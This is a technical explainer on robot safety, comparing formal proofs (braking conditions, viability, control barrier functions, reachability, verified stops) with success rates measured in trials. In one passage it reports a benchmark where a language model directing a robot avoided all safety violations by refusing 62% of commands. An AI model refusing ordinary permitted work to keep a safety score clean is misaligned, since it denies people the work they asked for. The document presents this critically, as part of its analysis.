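# Deterministic guarantees and statistical performance in robot safety: what formal proofs can and cannot promise

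## What a guarantee and a success rate each say about a robot

Robot safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep robots from injuring people or damaging their surroundings. Most robots in service are still single-purpose factory machines. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts their number at around 5 million. Each repeats a motion that an engineer programmed, usually behind a fence. Newer robots run on a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on data to turn observations into commands, and several makers want these robots to work next to people. Safety claims about either kind of robot rest on mathematical proofs, rates measured in trials, or both.

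### Two claims about one arm

Suppose a robot arm with six joints picks parts from a tray and sets them in a fixture. Its maker claims that joint 3, the elbow, never passes its limit of 150 degrees, and that the arm completed its task in 95 of 100 trials.

The claim about the elbow is a deterministic guarantee, meaning a proof that a property holds in every case that the stated assumptions cover. Written out, it has the form

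for every starting state in X₀, every disturbance in W and every time t ≥ 0: q₃(t) ≤ 150°

where q₃ is the elbow's angle, X₀ is the set of conditions in which the arm may start, and W collects the disturbances that the proof allows, such as a load of up to 5 kg or a small error in the angle sensor. An engineer derives the result from the arm's equations of motion and need not run the arm at all. One run in which the elbow passed 150 degrees while every assumption held would show that the proof, or the software built on it, contains a mistake. If someone hangs 9 kg on the gripper and the elbow overshoots, the proof is still correct and the elbow may still break.

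The claim about the task comes from counting successes. If Xᵢ is 1 when trial i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the maker has computed (X₁ + … + X₁₀₀)/100 = 0.95 and offers it as an estimate of the chance of success under the conditions of the trials, including the parts, tray and lighting. The maker didn't need an equation for the friction in the gearbox, because every trial used the real gearbox. But the estimate applies to a new tray or a darker room only to the extent that these resemble the old ones. Engineers call a difference between the conditions of testing and those of use a distribution shift, and a large one can make the estimate useless.

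He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define both kinds of claim formally. A system S is deterministically safe if it is safe in every scenario s that its environment can produce (∀s ∈ Env: S, s ⊨ safe), where "safe" means no collision, fall or excessive contact force. It is probabilistically safe if its expected failure rate over the distribution P of scenarios is below a threshold θ (E_P(s)[f(s)] < θ, where f(s) is 1 if the scenario ends in failure and 0 otherwise). The probabilistic definition permits failures, so its usefulness depends on how small θ is and whether P matches the real world. He and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. They argue that only probabilistic safety is achievable in practice for robots in complicated surroundings.

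A success rate of 95% falls far short of the aircraft figure, and the unit of counting matters too. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them are mistakes.

A perfect test record does not prove that a robot will never fail. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot, reports no safety violations by the models Claude and Gemini in 500 simulated turns per test condition. Yet a model that broke a rule once in 1,000 turns on average would get through 500 independent turns without a violation about 61% of the time. Such a record can support a statistical bound, which limits how often failures occur, at a stated confidence, under conditions like those sampled. Deliberate searches for failures have a similar limit. *Formal Methods in Robot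 Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which in its classic form covers every possible execution of a model of the system, from falsification, which looks for an input that breaks the rule and guarantees nothing if it finds none.

Some controllers have both a formal guarantee and statistical estimates of their performance. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), a learned policy proposes commands in place of a slower controller that plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem. A theorem guarantees that the system stays within its constraints and converges whatever the policy proposes, but only "nominally", for the model without disturbances. The theorem doesn't cover how often the robot actually applies the policy's proposals, or how its performance compares with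 that of the slower controller. To estimate both, the paper draws starting states at random, runs both controllers from each, and computes bounds on the averages. These bounds hold only for that distribution of starting states.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers, vendors and journalists mean different things when they call robots, or parts of robots, "deterministic". In a typical example, a July 2026 Mint report on humanoid safety describes traditional industrial robots as "deterministic" because they follow fixed rules and produce a constant result, while humanoids that run on AI are "probabilistic" and operate on "statistical likelihoods, not certainty". Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* likewise describes neural models as "not inherently deterministic" and calls for a "deterministic safety kernel" beside them.

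Many neural networks are repeatable, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Once training has fixed the weights, the network does the same arithmetic every time, apart from rounding differences on parallel chips. Designers add randomness to some models. Vision-language-action (VLA) models are large learned policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Some of them produce an action by diffusion, starting from random noise and refining it in steps. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) lists CogACT, TinyVLA and the π series among these diffusion-based models. Even they give the same output for the same input if the programmer fixes the starting noise.

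Repeatability is weak evidence of safety. A camera rarely delivers exactly the same image twice, so an engineer who knows that a network would repeat its answer to yesterday's image cannot infer from this how it will answer today's. For example, *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (2026) seeks a deterministic policy in an environment where the only uncertainty is the starting state and an unknown disturbance, but the guarantees it aims for are statistical.

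The chipmaker NXP uses "deterministic" to describe timing when it writes of sensing, processing and action in "tight, deterministic loops". In this sense, a control loop is deterministic if every response arrives within a fixed time; a low average delay is not enough. A controller could meet every deadline and still send a disastrous command each time. Timing does matter to proofs, because a proof about the elbow will usually assume that new commands arrive at fixed intervals, and a late command breaks that assumption.

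A deterministic safety guarantee is a proof that a property holds in every case the assumptions cover. It does not require the robot to behave the same way each time. *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (2026) describes a planner that draws its candidate motions at random. A filter certifies each command before the robot executes it, and a backup policy is available. The robot may take different paths on two runs from the same spot, but both are safe if the assumptions about the model, the map and the robot's tracking of its path hold.

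Vendors' texts often leave the meaning of "deterministic" open. Synapticon's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, on humanoids, separates a "deterministic safety loop" from "non-deterministic AI control", which could refer to fixed timing, repeatable rules or proof. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* is more explicit and uses deterministic safety to mean "if X happens, perform Y". Such a rule is repeatable, but that doesn't mean Y keeps anyone safe. Cutting the power to a walking robot, for example, may well be unsafe.

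### The layers between a decision and a motor

Most proofs and most measured rates concern one component of a robot, but a command passes through several on its way to a motor. The first is the learned policy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card of a VLA model, lists text, images and the robot's readings of its own body as inputs, and numerical robot actions as output. The card's evidence consists of counts. On a Dexmate robot, for instance, the success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the hours of data per task increased.

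Many robots have a safety filter below the policy, which checks each command and changes or replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The filter in *VLPSA* (2026) checks actions one at a time because a VLA model produces them in batches, and at a slower rate than the robot needs new commands. It leaves the policy as it is, with no retraining. A safety filter does not necessarily come with a proof. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a learned critic estimates whether the proposed action respects a constraint written in ordinary language, and if it does not, a second learned policy takes over. Both the critic and the second policy need evidence as much as the original policy does.

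The motor controller turns the surviving command into motor currents, typically hundreds or thousands of times a second. Engineers have long written this layer by hand, using equations that are well suited to proof, but some companies now train it. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid with a top layer that reasons slowly about goals, a middle layer that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and a bottom layer that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, the bottom layer is a neural network with 10 million parameters, and Figure AI says it replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. There is no public proof for that layer, and the company's demonstration came with no error rate or number of attempts.

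The certified safety controller is hardware separate from this chain, with its own inputs, such as an emergency-stop button or a laser scanner. It can slow the robot or cut its power, and assessors grade it by how rarely it fails dangerously. NVIDIA has launched a platform for this kind of safety control, Halos for Robotics. Amit Goel, an NVIDIA executive, told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often.

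A policy that behaves cautiously does not replace this hardware. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when a person enters their area, but describes the feature in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company's model card recommends separate low-level controllers and hardware safety functions underneath the model.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot differently, into four layers: physical interaction, system and middleware, algorithm and decision, and cloud and data. This suits its purpose of tracing how a fault or a cyberattack spreads, but it puts perception, learned policies, planning and control in one layer, which hides the boundary between a component with a proof and one without.

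### State, specification and safe set

To prove that the elbow never passes its limit, we first have to express that requirement mathematically. The state is the list of quantities that describe the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For the arm alone, it consists of twelve numbers, six joint angles and six joint speeds. A proof about collisions also needs the positions of obstacles. The specification is the mathematical statement of what the robot must or must not do, and the safe set contains all states that are safe under the specification. For the elbow limit, the safe set contains all states with 150° − q₃ ≥ 0.

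Manganaris and colleagues set out the standard notation. A robot's behaviour is a sequence of states, and a formula in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), specifies which sequences are acceptable. The elbow's specification becomes □(150° − q₃ ≥ 0). A version of the logic for continuously changing quantities also gives each run a robustness value, the margin by which the run keeps or breaks the rule. A run in which the elbow peaks at 146 degrees has a robustness value of 4 degrees.

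The same formula can therefore be used to prove something about all runs or to measure each of 100 trials. For example, Feng and colleagues propose measuring a robot's controllability partly by its "satisfaction rate" on control barrier functions, which other researchers use mainly for proofs. A reader who finds such a function in a safety document still has to check whether the writers used it for a proof or a measurement.

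The safe set includes some states from which the robot cannot avoid leaving it. An elbow at 149 degrees that is swinging outward at full speed is still in the set, although no motor could stop it in the one degree left before its limit. Proofs therefore have to account for how hard the joint can brake.

A specification also covers only what the state contains. He and colleagues mention a robot that might start a fire by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven, and Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, imagine a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Every joint could stay within its limits in both accidents. To forbid them, an engineer would need to include the bowl's material or the table's tilt in the state and have a sensor that measures it reliably. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) builds on the observation that many safety constraints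 depend only on the robot's physical relation to what is near it, which a short list of numbers such as laser distances and the robot's pose can capture. That is plausible for joint limits and collisions, but such a list would not include the bowl's material.

### Avoiding harm and finishing the task

Leaving the arm switched off trivially satisfies the elbow's specification. Any rule that only forbids things can have this defect. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, must repeatedly visit two offices, and must eventually reach the break room. If the robot never leaves the storage room where it starts, it obeys the conference room rule but doesn't visit the offices or reach the break room.

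A robot's count of safety violations and its task success rate each mean little without the other. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the language model qwen3:30b reached zero safety violations by refusing 62% of the commands it received. Judged by violations alone, it would look as good as a model that did the work safely. According to *To Do or Not to Do* (2026), research on robots that learn from human demonstrations has mostly judged policies by task success. That paper argues that a robot in the field should often decline to run its policy when safety is not guaranteed, even if that means a poor success score.

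Proofs can sometimes cover the task as well as safety. In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) add a supervisor to a robot that has learned a motion from demonstrations, such as the strokes of handwriting. The supervisor computes a backup plan from the robot's dynamics and steps in when the learned motion would be unsafe or miss the target. The proof that the robot stays safe and reaches the target does not depend on the learned motion. The target is a place, which is easy to write as a condition on the robot's state. "The laundry is folded" is much harder to write that way, and evidence that a robot can complete such tasks still comes from counting successes in trials.

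A safe state is a condition that a robot can enter and hold without causing harm. For an arm with brakes on its joints, that state is standstill. A two-legged robot, however, has to keep balancing. If it loses power, "it can fall over and crush you", as Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told Mint, and some humanoids now approach 200 pounds. The founder of Neura Robotics says that his company's 176-pound model first tries to recover its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if it cannot. Dexmate mounts its robots' long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which makes standstill a safe state for them.

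## Proofs that a joint stays within its limits

The easiest properties to prove about a robot are that its joints stay within their position, speed and torque limits. An encoder, a sensor on the joint's shaft, measures the angle directly, and the controller calculates speed from successive readings, so no camera or learned model has to estimate the state. The limits are fixed numbers from the manufacturer's data sheet. The motion involves no people or other machines, so the proof requires no assumptions about their behavior.

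Engineers can also enforce position and speed limits separately for each joint. In *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026), the filter that enforces joint limits solves one small problem per joint. Each problem has a closed-form solution, so the filter can run in the software layer that communicates with the motors, at the full rate of the control loop. Torque limits are harder to enforce because moving one joint puts load on the others.

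### The braking condition

Suppose a joint is at angle q and moves towards its upper limit q_max at speed v, and that its motor can always slow it at a rate of at least a. Under full braking the joint stops after a time v/a. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it travels a further v²/(2a). It stops in time if

q + v²/(2a) ≤ q_max

Suppose a hypothetical joint has a limit of 2.5 rad (about 143 degrees), a speed of 2 rad/s and a guaranteed deceleration of 5 rad/s². Braking takes 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 rad, so it must begin by 2.1 rad. If the braking command takes 10 ms to reach the motor, the joint travels 0.02 rad in that time, so the command must be sent by 2.08 rad. If a payload halves the deceleration, the braking distance doubles to 0.8 rad, and a joint that starts braking at 2.1 rad would stop at 2.9 rad, 0.4 rad past its limit. If there is a mechanical stop at 2.5 rad, the joint would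 hit it at 1.4 rad/s, about 70% of its original speed.

The left side of the condition, B, is the angle at which the joint would come to rest if it braked now. While the joint brakes at rate a, B stays constant, because dB/dt = v + (v/a)(−a) = 0. The controller can therefore pass on any command until B reaches q_max, when it must brake fully. A joint that starts with B ≤ q_max keeps B ≤ q_max for as long as it runs, and a mirror-image rule protects the lower limit.

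A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. The safe set q ≤ q_max is not forward invariant, because it includes states such as the elbow swinging outward at 149 degrees, but the smaller set B ≤ q_max is. Control barrier functions extend this idea to other constraints by restricting commands so that a safety margin cannot shrink too fast. The argument does not depend on which commands the policy outputs, so the policy can be a neural network of any size.

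A digital controller decides at intervals, so the proof has to allow for what happens between decisions. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer consider a car driving towards an obstacle. The car may accelerate only if it would still have room to brake after accelerating for one more reaction time under the worst permitted disturbance. They write this condition in a logic for programs that interact with physical motion, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X supports computer-checked proofs in that logic. For the invented joint, with no disturbance and a motor that might accelerate at 5 rad/s² during the 10 ms delay, the same condition moves the last braking point from 2.08 to 2.06 rad. Fulton and Platzer include every disturbance within the stated bounds, however rare. They point out that one with a probability of only 5% may still occur at some point in a long drive.

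### How separate limits come into conflict

A joint's permitted speed has to fall as the joint approaches its position limit. Solving the braking condition for v gives v ≤ √(2a(q_max − q)), which for the invented joint is 2 rad/s at 2.1 rad, 1 rad/s at 2.4 rad and zero at 2.5 rad. Clipping position and speed separately does not enforce this bound. Replacing any target beyond 2.5 rad with 2.5 rad still lets the joint arrive there at 2 rad/s, and no target can stop it instantly. Clipping the speed at 2 rad/s doesn't help, because the joint can still reach the position limit at that speed.

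*Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control* (Zanolli and Del Prete, 2023) describes a less crude method, which bounds the acceleration so that position and speed are both within limits at the next control step. For a step of length δt, the position limit requires an acceleration of at most 2(q_max − q − v·δt)/δt². With a 10 ms step, the invented joint at 2.47 rad and 2 rad/s gets a bound of +200 rad/s², which restricts nothing. One step later, at 2.49 rad, the bound is −200 rad/s², but the motor can reach only −5 rad/s², so no command satisfies both the position bound and the motor's limit.

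Some engineers work around this by putting a longer time step into the formula than the controller uses. The joint then starts braking earlier, but Zanolli and Del Prete note that this does not rule out the conflict. Others cap the joint's speed in proportion to its distance from the limit. The apple harvester's filter uses a factor of 5 per second, so a joint 0.4 rad from its limit may move at up to 2 rad/s. To follow this cap, a joint has to decelerate at five times its current speed, which at 2 rad/s is 10 rad/s². That is twice what the invented joint can produce, so at that speed it would need a factor of 2.5 or less. The filter's mathematics assumes that the motor can deliver the commanded speed.

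Torque limits complicate matters further. The torques that an arm needs for given joint accelerations are

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + G(q)

where M holds the inertias, the C term covers forces that the joints' motion exerts on one another, and G is gravity. The deceleration that a shoulder motor can produce therefore depends on whether the arm is stretched out, what it carries and how the elbow is moving. A position limit may demand a deceleration that the torque limit forbids.

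### Viability

A state is viable if at least one sequence of permitted commands keeps the robot within all its limits forever. For a single joint, that sequence can be full braking followed by standstill. The state at 2.49 rad and 2 rad/s is feasible, since it breaks no limit yet, but it isn't viable. A controller based on viability allows only commands that lead to another viable state. At least one such command always exists, because otherwise the present state would not be viable, so the bounds can no longer contradict each other.

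In *Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration/Torque Control of Robot Manipulators* (2018), Andrea Del Prete computes tight bounds on each joint's acceleration that guarantee a feasible future trajectory. Del Prete describes existing control architectures as reliant on hand-tuned heuristics. The calculation takes little enough computation to run in fast control loops, and a version of it is available in a control library. The library's documentation, LAAS's *tsid 1.8.0*, describes a function that returns acceleration bounds under which the limits hold at the next time step "and can be respected in the future".

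The 2018 method assumes that the joint accelerates exactly as commanded. Zanolli and Del Prete drop that assumption and add a disturbance of at most w̄ to the acceleration. In the worst case, the disturbance reduces the available deceleration from a to a − w̄, so the permitted speed becomes √(2(a − w̄)(q_max − q)). If the disturbance can reduce the invented joint's deceleration by a third, the braking distance grows from 0.4 to 0.6 rad. Sensor noise can be handled the same way. For a simple controller with position gain k_p and speed gain k_d, errors of up to w̄_q in the measured angle and w̄_v in the measured speed act like a disturbance of up to k_p·w̄_q + k_d·w̄_v. The algorithm also checks the motion within each time step, because a joint can start and end the step in viable states but cross its limit in between.

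The simulations testing the method used deliberately long time steps, which make violations easy to see. In one test, a model of the Baxter robot tried to move its first joint to a target 0.5 rad beyond the limit, under a constant disturbance equal to a third of the maximum acceleration. The one-step method and Del Prete's earlier method both broke the position and speed limits, though Del Prete's overshot the position limit by less. The new method stayed within both limits but produced larger oscillations in acceleration near the limit.

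If a robot takes torque commands, its controller must still convert these acceleration bounds into torque bounds. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the equation of motion above and reports running the controller on a real seven-joint Franka arm. The paper derives the joint-limit bounds algebraically, but the bounds that keep the arm from hitting itself come from a neural network, which was trained on 3 million simulated braking motions and classified 99.27% of test states correctly. Even the algebraic bounds depend on an accurate model of the arm's dynamics.

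### Learned policies within joint limits

A learned policy can work inside such bounds from the first day of training. Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, have a neural network output one number between −1 and 1 for each joint. At every decision step their method computes the range of safe accelerations, from a_min to a_max, and converts the network's output m into the command

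a_min + (1 + m)/2 × (a_max − a_min)

An output of 1 gives the highest safe acceleration and an output of −1 the lowest, so the network cannot output an unsafe one. The method finds the highest safe acceleration by working backwards from the case where the joint reaches its position limit at zero speed after braking as hard as the limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) allow.

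They compared this with the usual alternative in reinforcement learning, reducing the reward when the robot breaks or nears a limit. A simulated KUKA arm had to move all seven of its joints as fast as possible, which pushes them towards their limits. "Hard" penalties set the reward to zero after a violation, and "soft" ones reduced it gradually once a joint passed half its maximum position or speed. Each trained network produced 1,000 trajectories.

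| Method | Decisions per second | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed (optimum about 0.92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe acceleration range | 240 | 0.0% | 0.91 |
| Soft penalties | 240 | 8.0% | 0.51 |
| Hard penalties | 240 | 52.7% | 0.71 |
| Safe acceleration range | 20 | 0.0% | 0.88 |
| Soft penalties | 20 | 1.2% | 0.44 |
| Hard penalties | 20 | 41.5% | 0.58 |

The guarantee did not reduce the robot's performance here. A network trained with penalties learns to keep away from the limits, even though the task rewards working close to them. The claim that no network output can lead to a violation depends on the derivation, and the zeros in the table are mainly a check that the code matches it.

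Reflexxes, an existing library that generates motions within joint limits, assumes that the controller can change the acceleration at any moment. A comparison with Kiemel and Kröger's method shows how much this assumption matters. At 300 decisions per second, the two methods produced nearly identical motions, but at 10 per second, Reflexxes broke both the position and the speed limit.

This guarantee covers the trajectory that the software sends to the arm's controller, which follows it with some lag. *Torque Control with Joints Position and Velocity Limits Avoidance* (2023) warns that the robot can exceed its limits even when the reference trajectory stays within them, because the controller also reacts to disturbances and to the starting conditions.

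Torque limits need a different technique because the joints can no longer be treated separately. The method in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) always keeps a checked braking motion in reserve. Every 0.1 seconds, the network proposes a movement. The software appends a braking motion to a full stop, runs the whole sequence in a physics simulator and checks for torque violations and collisions. If there are none, the robot carries out the proposed movement. Otherwise, it brakes along the path that passed the check one step earlier. This method also relies on viability, but it uses a simulated stop instead of the formula v²/(2a).

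Kiemel and Kröger cut the maximum torque by 40% to make the limits more restrictive, then ran 900 simulated episodes per experiment. Without the torque check, a single arm exceeded the limit in 52.3% of episodes and a pair of arms in 84.3%. With the check, both figures fell to 0.0%. The check also reduced the number of targets reached per episode, from 8.90 to 8.20 for the single arm and considerably more for the pair, from 8.43 to 6.18. The result also depends on the simulator having accurate masses and inertias for the robot's links. They suggest subtracting a safety margin from the torque limits to cover part of the modeling error.

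### From the theorem to the motor

All these derivations use a guaranteed deceleration, usually a constant, but on real motors it may not be constant. *VRA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from a Hong Kong group unrelated to the Franka experiments, shows that an electric motor can run out of voltage when it has to brake hard at high speed. Hard braking takes a large current, and the voltage needed to drive that current rises with speed. The available deceleration is therefore weak at first and grows as the joint slows down. The braking condition, however, assumes full deceleration from the first instant, when the available deceleration is lowest.

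They tested both methods on a quadruped with wheels on its legs. A learned controller moved the whole body without information about the joint limits, which either Del Prete's bounds or the new method enforced at a lower level. In a two-legged jump, both methods worked when the bounds were computed over a 10 ms time step, though the joints oscillated near their limits. With a 50 ms step, Del Prete's bounds became unstable and the jump failed, while the new method completed it within the limits. When the robot stood on two legs and moved its upper limbs, Del Prete's bounds caused strong oscillations, and the task failed even with the better of the two time steps.

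The new method computes at each step which accelerations the remaining voltage allows. It performed better on hardware, but Zhang and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safety or establish forward invariance. Zanolli and Del Prete had already noted that real acceleration limits vary with the robot's state, which makes the viable states extremely difficult to compute. For now, an engineer who wants the proof has to choose a constant deceleration low enough for the robot to achieve at every speed, which makes the robot slower.

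Recent work on filters for learned policies states such conditions fairly openly. *VLPSA*, whose filter adjusts the joint speeds that a VLA model commands, extends its guarantee to the arm's real dynamics only if the low-level controller tracks those speeds closely enough. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) proves that every joint stays within its limits under a filter that predicts the next position from the commanded torque and picks the closest torque that satisfies the constraints. The paper calls this certificate conditional and reports experiments with a related joint-limit law. It advises anyone who wants to claim certified joint safety for a hardware run to log the filter's residuals and its slack, the amount by which the software relaxed a constraint. This is sensible advice because a filter that relaxes its constraint when it finds no solution will keep running smoothly after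 the theorem no longer applies.

### What the proof leaves open

The braking condition assumes that the motor or brake delivers the deceleration a when the controller commands it. A failed motor driver or a worn brake may deliver much less, and the proof doesn't cover such failures. An encoder that slips by 0.1 rad shifts every limit by the same amount, and the software shows no error. Manufacturers guard against these faults with certified speed limits and stops.

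Wrong figures for mass or friction are more common and harder to notice. One remedy is to assume the worst case. If the invented joint may ever carry the heavy payload, its controller can always use 2.5 rad/s² and start braking from full speed at 1.7 rad, even when the gripper is empty. Another remedy is to check the model while the robot runs. Fulton and Platzer derive monitors that compare each observed movement with the one that the equations predict. While the two match, their algorithm limits a learning system to actions that the proof covers. When they differ, it lifts the restriction, because the model behind the list of safe actions no longer fits, and rewards the system for returning to conditions that the model describes. Such a monitor could catch the heavy payload while the joint is still speeding up, but a first warning during braking at 2.1 rad would come too late.

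A robot can also do harm while its joints stay within their limits. Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated two-armed humanoid, ARMAR-6, to reach for targets using their safe acceleration ranges but no collision checks. It collided in 64.8% of its eight-second episodes, compared with 75.0% when it moved at random. The method kept every joint within its limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk throughout.

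## Proofs that a robot does not hit anything

A proof about joint limits needs only the robot's own angles and speeds, but a proof about collisions also needs the positions of the things the robot could hit and a bound on how fast they can move. Engineers mainly use three methods: control barrier functions, reachable sets combined with a backup stop, and machine-checked proofs about a model of the robot and its surroundings. All three depend on the measured positions being correct to within a stated error.

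### Control barrier functions

Let h be the distance between a robot and a wall, so that the safe set contains all states with h ≥ 0. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h does not decrease at the edge, that is, when dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This is little help to a controller, because it restricts nothing until the robot touches the wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe later methods that required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere. Those were too strict, since a robot that obeyed them could never move closer to the wall. The current definition lets the distance shrink, but more slowly the less of it is left:

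dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number with the unit "per second". A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, in every state, the robot has at least one command that satisfies the condition. The theory also permits a curve α(h) in place of a fixed multiple of h. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often choose the linear form, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses it. The condition is less restrictive than it may seem, because Ames and colleagues prove that if any controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded safe set, then, under a mild assumption about h, h is a CBF for that set with some suitable curve.

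Suppose the command u is the robot's speed towards the wall. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and 0.1 m left, the cap is 0.2 m/s, so if the policy commands 0.5 m/s, the robot moves at 0.2 m/s. At 0.05 m the cap is 0.1 m/s. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s, the distance shrinks as 0.1·e^(−2t) m, which is 1.4 cm after one second and never reaches zero.

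A robot that can move in several directions needs a rule for choosing among the permitted commands. The usual safety filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints. The constraint is linear because, for most robots, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.2 m/s and keeps the 0.3 m/s along it. A command away from the wall passes unchanged. Ames and colleagues give a formula for the answer when there is a single constraint and no limits on the command. Each further obstacle adds a constraint.

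Disturbances weaken the guarantee by an amount that an engineer can calculate. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a system under disturbance stays in an enlarged version of the safe set. If something pushes the robot towards the wall at up to 0.05 m/s, dh/dt can be as low as −2h − 0.05, which is zero at h = −0.025. The robot may end up 2.5 cm past the line, so the line should be at least 2.5 cm in front of the wall. The condition also drives the robot back afterwards, because a negative h makes the required dh/dt positive.

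### When the program has no solution

The wall example assumed that the motors set the speed directly. If the command is an acceleration a, then dh/dt = −v, where v is the speed towards the wall, and the command does not appear in the condition at all. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points to higher-order barrier functions as the remedy. They apply the same idea twice. The first condition says that αh − v must stay positive, so we treat αh − v as a barrier function in its own right, with a second gain β. Working out its rate of change gives

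a ≤ β(αh − v) − αv

With both gains at 2 per second, a robot 0.1 m from the wall at 0.2 m/s must brake at 0.4 m/s² or more.

At 1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the same robot must brake at 4 m/s². If its brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the robot in 0.67 m, a third of a meter before the wall. Changing β does not help, because β multiplies αh − v, which is zero in this state. A smaller α would have helped by slowing the robot earlier. With α at 1 per second, the filter would have limited the robot to 1 m/s at that distance.

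*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to work out in advance where such conflicts arise in systems with linear dynamics. It gives the region of states in which the program has a solution, and the smallest final gain that works throughout a given region. It also gives conditions for recognizing conflicts that no gain can remove. Most robot arms are not linear systems, so the engineer still has to show by other means that the filter will always find a command.

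### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Barrier functions leave open how to find an h that the robot's brakes can honor. Distance alone will not do, as a fast robot may still be far from an obstacle and unable to avoid it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from the robot's dynamics. For each state x, the value V(x) is the smallest distance to an obstacle that the robot would ever reach if it used the best possible commands from now on while disturbances were as bad as the model permits:

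V(x) = max over commands, min over disturbances, of the smallest distance at any later time

A positive value means that the robot has a safe way to continue, and a negative value means that a collision is unavoidable under the assumed models. When a robot moves straight at a wall and can brake at rate b, its best command is full braking, so V = h − v²/(2b). This is another form of the braking condition for joints.

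Most robots have no such formula, so a solver lays a grid over the states and works backwards in time from the collisions. With 100 grid points per variable, a ground robot described by its position and heading needs a million points. An arm with six joint angles and six joint speeds would need 10²⁴, which is more than any computer can store.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) finds that even when the grid is small enough, the computation is too slow to repeat for each new scene a moving robot observes. Derajić therefore trains neural networks offline on solved problems. V can never exceed the present distance to the obstacle, so the network learns only the amount to subtract from that distance, and this amount cannot be negative. However wrong the network is, its safe set never includes the inside of an obstacle on the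 robot's map, but it may include states from which the robot can no longer stop in time.

Another method in the dissertation replaces the grid with a search over sequences of extreme commands, which extends training to systems with up to 13 state variables. Derajić rightly calls the resulting functions "barrier candidates", since nobody has proved that they satisfy the CBF condition everywhere. In simulations and hardware experiments, ground and aerial robots avoided collisions better with these functions than with geometric and hand-designed alternatives.

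### A verified stop held in reserve

Unlike a wall, a person can walk into a parked robot, and no controller can prevent that contact. For robots among people, engineers therefore prove the weaker property that the robot is at rest before any contact with a person.

Matthias Althoff's group in Munich obtains this guarantee by checking one short piece of motion at a time, which avoids computing a safe set for all states in advance. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) applies the method to a simulated six-joint arm on a worktable. A learned policy picks a new joint target every 200 ms, and a shield checks the planned motion every 4 ms. Like Kiemel and Kröger's torque check, the shield adds a full stop along the same path to the end of each planned movement, here 4 ms long. It then encloses the space that each link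 will sweep in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Other capsules enclose everywhere the person's body parts could reach before the robot has stopped, given their measured positions and a top speed of 2 m/s. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule, the robot makes the planned movement. Otherwise it carries out the last braking motion that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which is safe. It makes each move only if a verified stop follows, so it always has a verified stop available. The software cannot compute the reachable sets exactly, so it uses larger sets that contain them. This can cause unnecessary stops, but it cannot make the software miss a possible collision.

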